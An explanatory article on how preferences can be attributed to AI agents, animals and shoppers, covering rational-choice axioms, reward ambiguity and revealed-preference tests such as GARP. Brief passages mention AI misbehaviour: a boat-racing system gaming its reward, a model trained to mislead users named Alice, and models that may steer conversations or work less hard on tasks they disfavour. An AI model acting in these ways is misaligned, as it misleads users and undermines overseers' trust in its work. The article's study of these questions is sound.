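# Operational criteria for attributing preferences to AI agents and other systems

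## Preferences, behaviour and rival interpretations

Attributing a preference to a system means claiming that it favours one outcome over another. People make such claims about each other, about animals and companies, and increasingly about AI systems. An attribution criterion is a rule for deciding, from evidence about a system, which preferences to attribute to it, if any. A common difficulty for such rules is that the same behaviour usually fits several different preferences under different assumptions about the system's beliefs or competence.

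A chess program that loses every game may want to win but play badly, or it may want to lose and be good at losing. It may also have no goal, and its moves may come from a process unconnected to the result. All three interpretations fit the record of results.

Real programs come close to this. Lichess, an online chess server, hosts a bot called WorstFish that uses the strong engine Stockfish 14 to find the worst move in each position, and its author challenges visitors to lose to it. It does not always lose, and one recorded game ended in stalemate. A program that picks its moves at random also loses to almost any practised player. A commenter in the forum thread *chess elo of random play* puts such a program's strength at roughly 477 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating scale, measured against weakened versions of Stockfish.

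With enough games, an observer could tell WorstFish from a random mover, because a random mover will sometimes capture an undefended queen and WorstFish will avoid it. More games would not help the observer decide whether WorstFish wants to lose or wants to win but has a comparison reversed in its code. Both interpretations fit how it chooses moves, which is to use an engine built to find winning moves and play the one the engine rates lowest. Most people would settle the matter by reading the author's description of the bot, but that is evidence about the author's intentions and adds nothing to the evidence of the moves.

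### Preference, stated and revealed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" or "desired" applies to a single thing, and subjective because it belongs to an agent. On the second interpretation above, the chess program prefers losing to drawing and drawing to winning.

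Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, with no reference to mental states, though most economists have not gone that far. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the distinction but define it in different ways. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *AI Revealed Preferences* by requiring the model to perform the task it picks, since a choice in an imagined scenario has no consequences for the chooser.

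Theorists also disagree about whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only such patterns. Mentalists hold that they are states of mind, so a machine may behave as if it were choosing without having any preferences. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in evaluating options and producing action, which leaves open whether machines have preferences. Wang and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, and they make no claim about consciousness.

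### States, actions, policies and rewards

Much of the technical work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training systems to make sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment. In chess, it is the position on the board and whose turn it is. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as making a legal move. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A chess program's policy covers even positions that never arise in its games, so a record of those games shows only part of the policy.

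A utility function is a numerical scale on which preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A reward function is a utility given step by step. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, it assigns a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each move from a state $s$, by an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. The agent's total for a whole sequence of steps is

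$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected total. A program that wants to lose might have a reward of 1 for being checkmated and 0 for everything else. A programmer who knows the reward can in principle calculate the optimal policy. Attribution runs in the opposite direction, from the policy, or a sample of it, back to the reward.

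### The ideal model of rationality

Going backwards requires some assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. The usual starting point is an ideally rational agent, which has five features:

- Its preferences are complete: for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
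- Its beliefs are coherent, in that they obey the laws of probability.
- It knows which options it has.
- It picks the best of them.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument also assumes that the next swap is always worth some payment, whatever has gone before, and critics dispute this assumption.

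When outcomes are uncertain, the ideal agent ranks gambles by expected utility. For a lottery $L$ that gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$,

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which an agent's preferences fit this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if an agent ranks $L_1$ above $L_2$ and $L_2$ above $L_3$, it is indifferent between $L_2$ and some mixture of $L_1$ and $L_3$. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does.

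That function is unique except for its scale and zero point, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the chess program is indifferent between a guaranteed draw and a gamble with a 40% chance of losing and a 60% chance of winning. Utilities of 1 for a loss, 0.4 for a draw and 0 for a win represent this. So do 15, 9 and 5, since 40% of 15 plus 60% of 5 is 9. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a loss has "twice the utility" of a draw, or whether one program wants to lose more than another program does.

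The theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's choices. The agent need not contain such a function or calculate with one. As *Decision Theory* puts it, rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. For example, a utility function that represents WorstFish's choices has to be higher for losing, even though the engine inside WorstFish produces higher numbers for better winning chances. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether utility ever corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of preferences.

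Few real systems choose the best option every time, so most applied work uses a noisy version of the ideal. Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics, makes better options more likely without making them certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right),$$

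where $P(c)$ is the probability of choosing option $c$ and $\beta$ is a "rationality parameter" that runs from zero (random choice) towards infinity (always the best option). Take two moves, a blunder with utility 1 and a sound move with utility 0. The probability of the blunder is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$, which is 50% when $\beta=0$, 73% when $\beta=1$ and 95% when $\beta=3$.

Even this small example is ambiguous. An observer who sees the blunder 73% of the time can infer a utility gap of 1 with $\beta=1$, or a gap of 2 with $\beta=0.5$, because only the product of the two affects behaviour. A worse problem is that a program that values losing, with $\beta=3$, behaves exactly like one that values winning, with $\beta=-3$. The usual restriction to positive $\beta$ rules out the second reading by assumption.

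### Four kinds of rival interpretation

Rival interpretations are different assignments of preferences, beliefs and reasoning ability that fit the same evidence. There are four kinds, some more troublesome than others.

Different utility functions can make the same choices best. The simplest case is a change of scale, but the rewards can also differ in less obvious ways. Suppose one program gets a reward of 1 for losing a game. Another gets the same reward, plus a bonus whenever it falls behind in pieces, and loses the bonus when it catches up or the game ends. Leaving discounting aside, the bonuses sum to zero in every game, so the same moves are best for both programs. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero once the game is over. Over a whole game the added terms cancel,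 leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting position and not on any move. No number of games could tell the two programs apart. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity often does no harm, because someone who only wants to compute the best policy can use either reward function.

*Different beliefs.* The losing program might want to win but believe it is playing losing chess, a variant won by getting rid of all one's pieces. Giving away the queen would then be sensible. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. With animals, observers can usually guess the desires (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and infer the beliefs from them and the animal's actions. With language models, observers are often unsure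 of both, so many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain the same actions. Even a person's beliefs can be indefinite. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

*Different reasoning errors.* Here the program wants to win and knows the rules, but makes errors in choosing its moves. Boltzmann rationality allows for random errors, but human errors are often systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities as examples. If a player makes the same mistake every time, a method that models errors only as random noise will mistake it for a preference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without any assumptions about the errors, every reward function is compatible with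 every policy. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs normative assumptions about what counts as an error or a goal, and that these assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone.

*Agent or mere mechanism.* The program might be a long table of positions and replies, in which case saying that it wants something may add nothing. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests the simpler explanation. They raise a similar doubt about a language model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Its answers are misleading, but it is probably producing a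 trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

### What a criterion has to specify

Because rival interpretations can fit the same behaviour, a criterion for attributing preferences must specify which evidence counts, how to choose among the interpretations that fit, what form the answer takes, and when to attribute no preferences.

The first of these includes deciding what to count as one system. The forum thread on random chess also describes an engine that flips a coin before each game, then plays as Stockfish on heads and as Worstfish on tails. Its results over hundreds of games would suggest indifference between winning and losing, even though its moves within any single game would suggest a strong preference. Whether it has one preference, two or none depends on whether the criterion treats the games together or separately.

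Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, offers an unusually complete example of a criterion. His setting is a cellular automaton, a simple artificial world of cells that change according to fixed rules, where nothing comes labelled as an agent. The evidence is a structure, meaning a pattern of cells at a given time. The selection rule is Bayes' theorem:

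$$P(u \mid str) = \frac{P(str \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str)}.$$

The term $P(str \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise $u$ would have picked this structure, and $P(u)$ can favour simpler utility functions. The rule assigns a probability to every possible utility function. For a meaningless structure, only constant utility functions, under which all outcomes are equally good, should get high probability, which amounts to attributing no preferences to it. The rule also gives little weight to outcomes that would occur with almost any structure. For example, entropy rises around almost every structure, so its rise is little evidence that any particular one "wants" it.

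The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and Oesterheld acknowledges that the prior probabilities are ultimately subjective. Applied to the losing chess program, his rule would favour "it wants to lose" over "it wants to win and has a sign error", largely because it assumes a roughly rational chooser.

Simpler criteria often cannot yield the result that a system has no preference. One basic revealed-preference rule counts X as at least as good as Y whenever the system picks X from a set that also contains Y. If a system picks from every set of options, the rule gives a complete set of comparisons, even if the picks are random. Forced-choice experiments have a similar weakness. The subject must take one of the options offered, so a pick does not distinguish a strong preference from a weak one, or from indifference or uncertainty. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested how much this matters for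 language models. When models could answer neutrally while stating their preferences, those statements matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much more closely. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below.

### What people want the criteria for

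One use of attributing preferences to AI systems is to predict their behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with preferences among tasks may steer conversations towards the tasks it prefers, or work less hard on the others. Smith and colleagues discuss strategic deception, which by definition involves trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so labelling an example of it requires a judgement about what the system is trying to achieve.

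A second use is learning what humans want. Reward functions written by hand can reward the wrong behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a boat-racing game in which an AI system learned to score highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. Inferring the reward from human behaviour might avoid this problem, but it requires a criterion that accounts for human error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a reward is the right target even if it can be inferred, because they think people act on reasons and values that a ranking of outcomes leaves out.

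The third use is deciding what would count as satisfying a system's own preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) treats preferences as a possible measure of a model's welfare, on the explicit condition that models have welfare. Even people's choices are an imperfect measure of their welfare, because people also choose out of concern for others or for justice.

Ambiguity matters more for some of these uses than for others. Doubling a system's utility function does not change its choices, but, as Oesterheld notes, it gives the system more weight in any sum across individuals. Similarly, predicting the losing chess program's next move in an ordinary game does not require knowing whether it wants to lose or wants to win but has a bug. Someone who hopes to do the program a favour does need to know, because they should repair the code if it wants to win and leave it alone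 if it wants to lose.

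## Revealed preference: reading preferences from choices

The simplest revealed-preference rule infers comparisons even from random picks, so economists also test for consistency. They list the comparisons implied by a record of choices and check whether a single preference could have produced all the choices. If so, they attribute one of the preferences that fit. If not, the chooser may have made mistakes or changed its tastes, or the observer may have described the options wrongly.

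### The weak and generalised axioms

In 1938, Samuelson proposed inferring a shopper's preferences from only prices and the quantities she buys. If she buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, she reveals a preference for the first. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend on apples and pears, and let (2, 4) mean two apples and four pears. One week an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2. The next week the prices swap.

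| Price of an apple, a pear | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2, 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

Each week the buyer could have had the other week's bundle and kept 2 in change, so the two purchases reveal opposite preferences. Indifference does not explain this if more fruit is better than less. In the first week the buyer could have spent the full 10 on (6, 2), which is (4, 2) plus two more apples. The buyer chose (2, 4) instead, so must like it strictly better than (4, 2). By the same reasoning, the buyer in the second week must like (4, 2) strictly better than (2, 4).

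The weak axiom only compares bundles two at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can pass every pairwise check and still reveal a cycle, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. But it also forbids some harmless behaviour, such as buying different bundles on two visits at the same prices because both are equally good. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the version in general use now, allows such ties.

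Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it with two relations. Let $x^t$ be the bundle bought at prices $p^t$. Write $x^t \,R\, y$ if $y$ would have cost no more than $x^t$ at those prices, and $x^t \,P\, y$ if it would have cost strictly less. A record satisfies GARP if it contains no sequence of purchases such that

$$x^{1}\,R\,x^{2}\,R\,\cdots\,R\,x^{K} \quad\text{and}\quad x^{K}\,P\,x^{1}.$$

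The fruit buyer fails with a cycle of length two.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good will satisfy GARP. A forbidden cycle would require the utility of the first bundle to be at least that of the second, and so on down to the last, whose utility would then have to exceed that of the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. For any finite record of purchases, the following are equivalent:

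- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers $u^t$, and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, such that $u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$.
- There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. (Concavity means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)

The second condition makes the test practical, because a computer can search for the numbers by linear programming. One can read $u^t$ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda^t$ as the utility of one more unit of money at that time. For the fruit buyer, the conditions are $u^2 \le u^1 - 2\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 2\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. Where the numbers do exist, a formula turns them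 directly into a utility function that fits:

$$U(x) = \min_t\,\left[u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x - x^t)\right].$$

This function is one of many that fit the purchases. Suppose a second buyer with 20 to spend picks (10, 5) when apples cost 1 and pears 2, and (5, 10) when the prices swap. Neither bundle was affordable when the buyer chose the other, so the record passes the consistency test. For $a$ apples and $b$ pears, Afriat's formula can give $\min(a+2b,\,2a+b)$, less a constant, but the product $ab$ fits the same purchases equally well. The first function ranks twenty apples and no pears as equal to (10, 5), while the second ranks them as no better than nothing. Further purchases at other prices would narrow the range of functions that fit, but a finite record always leaves more than one.

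The theorem also depends on the assumption that more is better, or at least that some nearby bundle is always better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without such an assumption the test has no content, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything, so a constant utility function fits any record. The observer therefore has to decide beforehand which things are goods. This is easy with fruit. In chess, WorstFish, the bot that plays the worst move it can find, would seem terrible at maximising goods to an observer who assumed that having pieces is good, but quite competent to one who counted lost pieces as the good.

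Passing the test does not show that the chooser's aims are sensible either. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models, but stresses that a model could pass them all while pursuing a terrible objective.

### Measuring inconsistency

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so one slip in a hundred purchases is enough to fail it. In 1973 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a record fails. The method shrinks each budget by a factor $e$ from 0 to 1, so that a purchase counts as evidence that the buyer preferred the chosen bundle to another only if the other was cheaper by a wide enough margin. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear.

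For the fruit buyer, the shrunken budget each week is $10e$ and the other bundle costs 8. If $e$ is above 0.8, the budget is more than 8, so each bundle is revealed to be strictly better than the other, which is a contradiction. At $e=0.8$ the budget is exactly 8, and each bundle is revealed to be only at least as good as the other. This is consistent with GARP, so the index is 0.8.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, disputes the interpretation used in many empirical papers, which would report that this buyer wastes 20% of their income. The 20% figure happens to be right for the fruit buyer, who could have bought the same two bundles in the opposite weeks for 16 instead of 20. But Echenique constructs another pair of purchases, also with an index of 0.8, for which swapping the occasions saves 35%. The figures differ because breaking one link breaks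 a cycle, so the index reflects only the link that takes the least shrinking to break. Calling the spending wasteful also assumes that the shopper could have reached the same level of satisfaction for less, but it is unclear what "satisfaction" would mean when no utility function fits the record.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, observe that the index is widely used but its motivation is often poorly understood. Echenique recommends a more careful wording, which he credits to them. Under this wording, an index of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the shopper could never have done better while spending 20% less.

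The index can also be the same for two people who differ in ways that look important. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8, although most people would call Alice more consistent and a single preference predicts nearly everything she buys.

### Whether a test could have caught anyone

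A record that passes is informative only if an inconsistent chooser would probably have failed. Economists call the probability of such a failure the power of the test, and it depends on the budgets. If no two budget lines cross, no set of purchases can violate GARP. The fruit buyer's two lines cross, but a buyer who spent all the money at random would still usually pass. In the first week, a bundle with $a$ apples comes with $(10-a)/2$ pears. At the second week's prices it would cost $5 + 1.5a$, which is within the budget only if $a$ is at most $3\tfrac{1}{3}$, a third of the range from 0 to 10. Likewise, only a third of the second week's line is within the budget at the first week's prices. A violation requires both purchases to fall in those thirds, so a random buyer fails one time in nine. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, report a similar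 figure, about 12%, for a different pair of budgets.

More budgets help, although Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, warn that even ten purchases may be too few. They compare this to a student passing a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. The usual safeguard, due to Stephen Bronars, is to simulate random choosers on the same budgets and count how many violate GARP. In an experiment on generosity that Andreoni and colleagues re-examine, 75% of simulated random choosers violated GARP, against 9% of the real subjects, which is good evidence that the subjects were not choosing at random. In a second experiment, on gambles, 91% of simulated random choosers and 44% of real subjects violated it.

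Random choice is a weak benchmark, however, because real but inconsistent people might all choose far from the points where the budgets cross. The test would then miss them even if it catches most random choosers. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial subjects by combining choices that different people actually made, and count how many fail the test. For one pair of budgets, 25% or 0% of these subjects fail, depending on where the real choices lie, while 12% of random choosers fail in both cases.

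*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports a GARP experiment on a worm with 302 neurons. The researchers clamped each worm at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying a nutritious species of bacteria and the other a mediocre one, and counted how many times its throat pumped in each. Pumps served as money, so diluting a food raised its price, because the worm had to pump more often to get the same number of bacteria. Worms generally pumped more for the better food, but switched when it was dilute enough. The team found no GARP violations across seven budget lines, though the strength of this evidence depends a good deal on the test's power to detect them.

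A random chooser would pass that test 87% of the time, by the researchers' own calculation. They also predicted that worms would pass a stricter test, a set of eleven budget lines that random choosers pass only 6% of the time, with a probability of 98% or more. But they extrapolated this from a fitted curve, and no worm faced those budgets. Each worm saw only one budget, for twelve minutes, and the team averaged across worms, so the study could not test whether any individual worm's choices were consistent. It shows that the average worm responds to price in an orderly way, which is a weaker claim than that each worm has a consistent preference.

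Passing even a demanding consistency test does not imply much thought. Katzen and colleagues say explicitly that consistency in this sense neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning. They trace the worms' choices to a simple steering habit, in which the worm bends its head further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Andreoni and colleagues mention a study in which even very drunk people chose fairly consistently.

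### What counts as the same option

The fruit buyer bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, perhaps taking a high price as a sign of quality. If so, a pear priced at 2 is a different good from a pear priced at 1, and the choices in the two weeks do not contradict each other. An observer cannot use GARP to test this explanation, because they have to decide which options are the same before applying it.

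In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argues that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, without some view of what the person is trying to do. In one example, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the fruit bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks the standard consistency conditions, because adding an apple that nobody eats changes the guest's choice from nothing to an apple. Yet the guest is reasonable, and wants an apple but does not want to be the person who takes the last one. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would refuse if the invitation were to tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host.

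The obvious repair is to put the relevant feature into the description, so that "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains" are different options. John Broome's example of Maurice shows the problem with this repair. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. This looks like a cycle, but Maurice can reply that staying at home when nobody has suggested mountaineering is a different option from staying at home after turning it down. The reply is plausible here, but anyone can make it about any cycle. If every difference between two situations is allowed to count, the axioms don't rule out any pattern of choices.

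Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, but the day of the week usually is not. To apply this rule, an observer must already have a view about which preferences are reasonable, so the rule requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann argued no method can avoid.

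Experiments on animals and a slime mould raise the same issue. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman, in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), offered the single-celled slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* patches of food that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences between pairs of patches were transitive, but adding a third, worse patch changed its preference between the original two. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose their favourite much more often when the third option was there. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an inferior option should not alter the preference between the others. Bateson (2002) found a milder version in starlings choosing between foods whose number of pellets varied to different degrees. The birds'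 choices were transitive, but they favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when a third was available. Hemingway (2021) cites similar effects in frogs and fish, and notes that the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood.

Most researchers take such results to mean that these organisms value options by comparing them with the available alternatives, rather than giving each a fixed value. Other possible explanations resemble Maurice's reply. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) presents a model in which an animal that gathers food as fast as possible violates both transitivity and independence, because the foods available now indicate which foods will be available soon. For that animal, a seed in a rich patch and the same seed in a poor patch are different prospects. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality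 in Animal Choice*, by Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, focuses on the animal's state. An extra food option can change how much a starling has eaten, and a well-fed bird may reasonably choose differently from a hungry one.

These explanations are better than redescribing the options at will because they can be tested and shown to be wrong. A researcher can equalise the birds' hunger and check whether the effect disappears, or measure whether foods occur together in the wild. Such independent evidence is harder to find for a new kind of chooser, such as an AI system, because nobody knows in advance which differences between two prompts or two menus should matter to it.

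### Tastes, beliefs and attention

Even with the options fixed, inferring preferences from choices assumes that tastes stay the same throughout. Echenique notes that if preferences can change with every purchase, they can explain any record of choices. Tastes often do change over quite short periods. In the worm experiment, a day's exposure to both foods strengthened the preference for the better one, so the team had to analyse trained and untrained worms separately.

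The inference also assumes that the chooser knows what it is choosing. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a critic of revealed preference, gives the example of Romeo, who chooses death because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. His choice does not show that he prefers death to life with her. Hausman argues that choices follow from preferences and beliefs together, so preferences cannot simply be patterns of choice. In his view, they are mental states that help to cause and explain choices, and each is an overall comparative evaluation of the alternatives.

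Johanna Thoma replies on behalf of the behaviourists in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that an observer needs to know something about Romeo's beliefs, but only to describe his options. Romeo believes he is choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his choice reveals a preference between those two. Once the options are described as the agent sees them, she argues, the preference can still be nothing more than a pattern of choice. This concedes a little to mentalism but keeps the main attraction of the behavioural view, which is that economists can model a chooser without committing themselves to any theory of what goes on inside it. That attraction is greater when the choosers include companies, worms and computer programs.

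The two positions differ in how they explain behaviour when beliefs change. If a messenger tells Romeo that Juliet is alive, he will put the poison down. Hausman can explain this by a single preference that stays the same while a belief changes. On Thoma's account, Romeo now faces different options, and predicting what he will do requires knowing preferences over them that his earlier choice did not reveal. That is a real disadvantage for anyone who wants to predict behaviour in new circumstances. The disagreement matters less than it seems when the aim is only to attribute a preference from a given record of choices, because both accounts need information about beliefs that the record does not contain. Methods that try to measure beliefs and utilities together start from this problem.

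Limited attention causes a similar problem. Suppose the fruit buyer never noticed the change in prices, or saw only the pears in the first week and only a few of them in the second. The buyer cannot have rejected options they never saw, so the record supports fewer comparisons than a GARP test uses.

### Rules for inconsistent choosers

If a record fails the consistency test, the observer can decline to attribute any preference. But nearly all real choosers fail it sometimes, so economists have looked for rules that recover part of a preference from inconsistent choices.

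Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed the most cautious of these in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They separate the options on offer from the frame, meaning features of the situation, such as which option is the default, that affect the choice but should not affect its value to the chooser. Their rule ranks x above y only if the chooser never picks y when x is also available, in any frame. The resulting rankings never form a cycle, provided the observer has seen choices from every relevant set of options, but there may be few of them. As *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out, an incomplete ranking does not always determine what the agent would select, so its predictive power is in question. Bernheim and Rangel let an observer discard choices made under conditions known to mislead, if there is outside evidence that the chooser misunderstood the options.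 Discarding more choices restores more of the ranking but makes the result depend more on that evidence.

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay suppose that the chooser has a complete and stable preference but considers only some of the options and picks the best of those. Their one assumption about attention is that removing an option the chooser had not noticed leaves the set of noticed options unchanged. So if removing y changes the choice from x to something else, the chooser must have noticed y. Since the chooser still picked x when y was available, the chooser prefers x to y.

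These two rules can give opposite answers. Imagine a café whose menu varies from day to day, and a diner who orders as follows:

| Available | Order |
|---|---|
| pasta, curry | pasta |
| pasta, curry, salad | pasta |
| pasta, curry, burger | burger |
| pasta, curry, burger, salad | burger |
| curry, burger | curry |
| curry, burger, salad | curry |
| curry, salad | salad |

Pasta and curry are both available in the first four rows, and the diner never orders the curry. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, pasta ranks above curry.

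When curry, burger and salad are available, the diner orders curry, but switches to salad if the burger is removed. By the attention rule, the diner must have noticed the burger and preferred the curry to it. When pasta, curry and burger are available, the diner orders the burger, but switches to curry if the pasta is removed. By the same rule, the diner must have noticed the pasta and preferred the burger to it. Since the diner prefers curry to burger and burger to pasta, curry ranks above pasta.

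In one simple story that explains the second answer, the diner likes curry best, then the burger, then pasta, then salad. The café prints the curry in small type under the burger, in a corner that a photograph of the pasta covers whenever pasta is available, so the diner notices the curry only on days with a burger and no pasta. This story fits every row of the table, but so does one in which the diner finds curry less appealing on days when pasta is available, perhaps because the kitchen neglects it. The orders don't distinguish the two diners, but watching where the diner looks would help, as would reading the dishes aloud before taking the order.

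In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin treat some choices as errors, provided the observer makes explicit assumptions about beliefs. In a case of the sort they have in mind, a fair coin has come up tails five times in a row, and a gambler turns down a bet that pays 11 on tails for one that pays 10 on heads. The expected payments are 5.5 and 5. If the gambler cares only about the money, the choice shows a mistaken belief that heads is due. An observer can then correct for the belief and conclude that the gambler prefers more money to less. This inference depends on the assumption that only money matters to the gambler, because someone who enjoys winning on heads would make the same choice without being mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that choices cannot reveal mistakes without such assumptions, but argue that the assumptions are often quite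 safe, since few people care about a coin for its own sake.

If the café diner notices the curry but wrongly thinks it contains peanuts, the days they don't order it are weak evidence about how much they would enjoy it. To account for this, the observer has to know about the false belief from something other than the orders.

### Incomplete preferences

All of these rules except Bernheim and Rangel's assume that the chooser has a complete ranking, which error or inattention sometimes hides. But the chooser may have no ranking between some of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways this can happen. A person may have a preference that more information or reflection would uncover. The preference may be able to develop in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Or the options may be so different in kind that the person cannot weigh them against each other,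 for example when asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

The fruit buyer may have made no mistake, because the buyer's preferences may be incomplete. In the first week the buyer took (2, 4) when (6, 2) was affordable, and in the second took (4, 2) when (2, 6) was affordable. Suppose the buyer has no settled view on how many apples make up for losing two pears, or the reverse, and ranks one bundle above another only when it contains at least as much of both fruits and more of one. Then nothing affordable was better than what the buyer took in either week. The efficiency index of 0.8 would then measure a departure from a complete preference, which this buyer does not have.

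Such a buyer could still end up worse off. Starting with (6, 2), the buyer might swap it for (2, 4), then swap that for (4, 2), since neither new bundle is worse than the one given up. The buyer would then have two fewer apples than at the start. Michael Mandler, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005), argues that people with incomplete preferences can avoid this by keeping what they have unless the alternative is better. Their choices may look intransitive to an observer who reads every refusal to swap as a preference, but they do not end up with less than they started with.

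Incomplete preferences are hard to tell from indifference in practice, because both can lead a chooser to pick either option. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok show in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006) that choices can sometimes separate them. A buyer who is indifferent between (6, 2) and (2, 4) will always take (7, 2), which has one more apple, over (2, 4). A buyer who cannot compare them may go on picking either one after the extra apple is added. To see the difference, an observer would have to offer each pair repeatedly, with and without the extra apple, while the buyer's tastes stayed the same.

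## Separating preferences from beliefs

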